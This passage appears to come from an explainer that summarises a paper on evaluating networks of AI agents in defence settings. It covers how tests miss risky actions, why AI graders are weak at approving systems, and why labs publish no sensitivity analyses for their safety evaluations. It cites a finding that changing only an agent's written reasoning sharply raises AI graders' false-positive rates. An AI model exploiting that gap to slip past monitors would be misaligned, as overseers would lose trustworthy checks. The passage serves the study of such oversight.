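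In one scenario, an agent makes two proposals, one to move a maintenance unit to a different support area and the other to move the unit protecting the main force an hour before an attack. A tester might put both in the class "reassign a unit" and examine only the first, although the second could be disastrous.

In another scenario, an agent monitors ships and chooses which sources to consult. If testers change the conditions, the agent may consult different sources, so the testers can't tell whether the new conditions or the new information changed the result. In a third, an allied country connects its own system after the tests, so the list of connections the testers approved is out of date.

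Because the boundaries between agents are unclear, Richard and colleagues also have less confidence in step-by-step integration, in which testers check only the connections added at each stage.

Richard and colleagues suggest choosing tests from whole sequences of actions instead of single inputs. People cannot read thousands of such long records. AI graders can help, but they cite a study in which changing only an agent's written reasoning, and none of its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI graders better for deciding which records people should read than for approving a system.

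For cases where testers can't get the evidence they need, the paper proposes setting conditions under which existing results expire and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The paper draws on a literature review, interviews and invented scenarios, so it identifies weaknesses in the usual methods but doesn't measure how many faults those methods miss.

### The missing sensitivity analysis

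None of these institutions appears to have published a sensitivity analysis showing how its decisions would change with different thresholds, more effort on prompting, or a different selection of tests. OpenAI comes closest by reporting biology scores with and without refusals, which lets readers recalculate some of the results. The US guidebook explains why testers should examine several levels of a system, but not how to divide a budget between them.

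Developers could also check their first-stage tests by occasionally running the in-depth evaluation on a model that passed them. Finding even one dangerous capability this way would show that the first stage needs to change.
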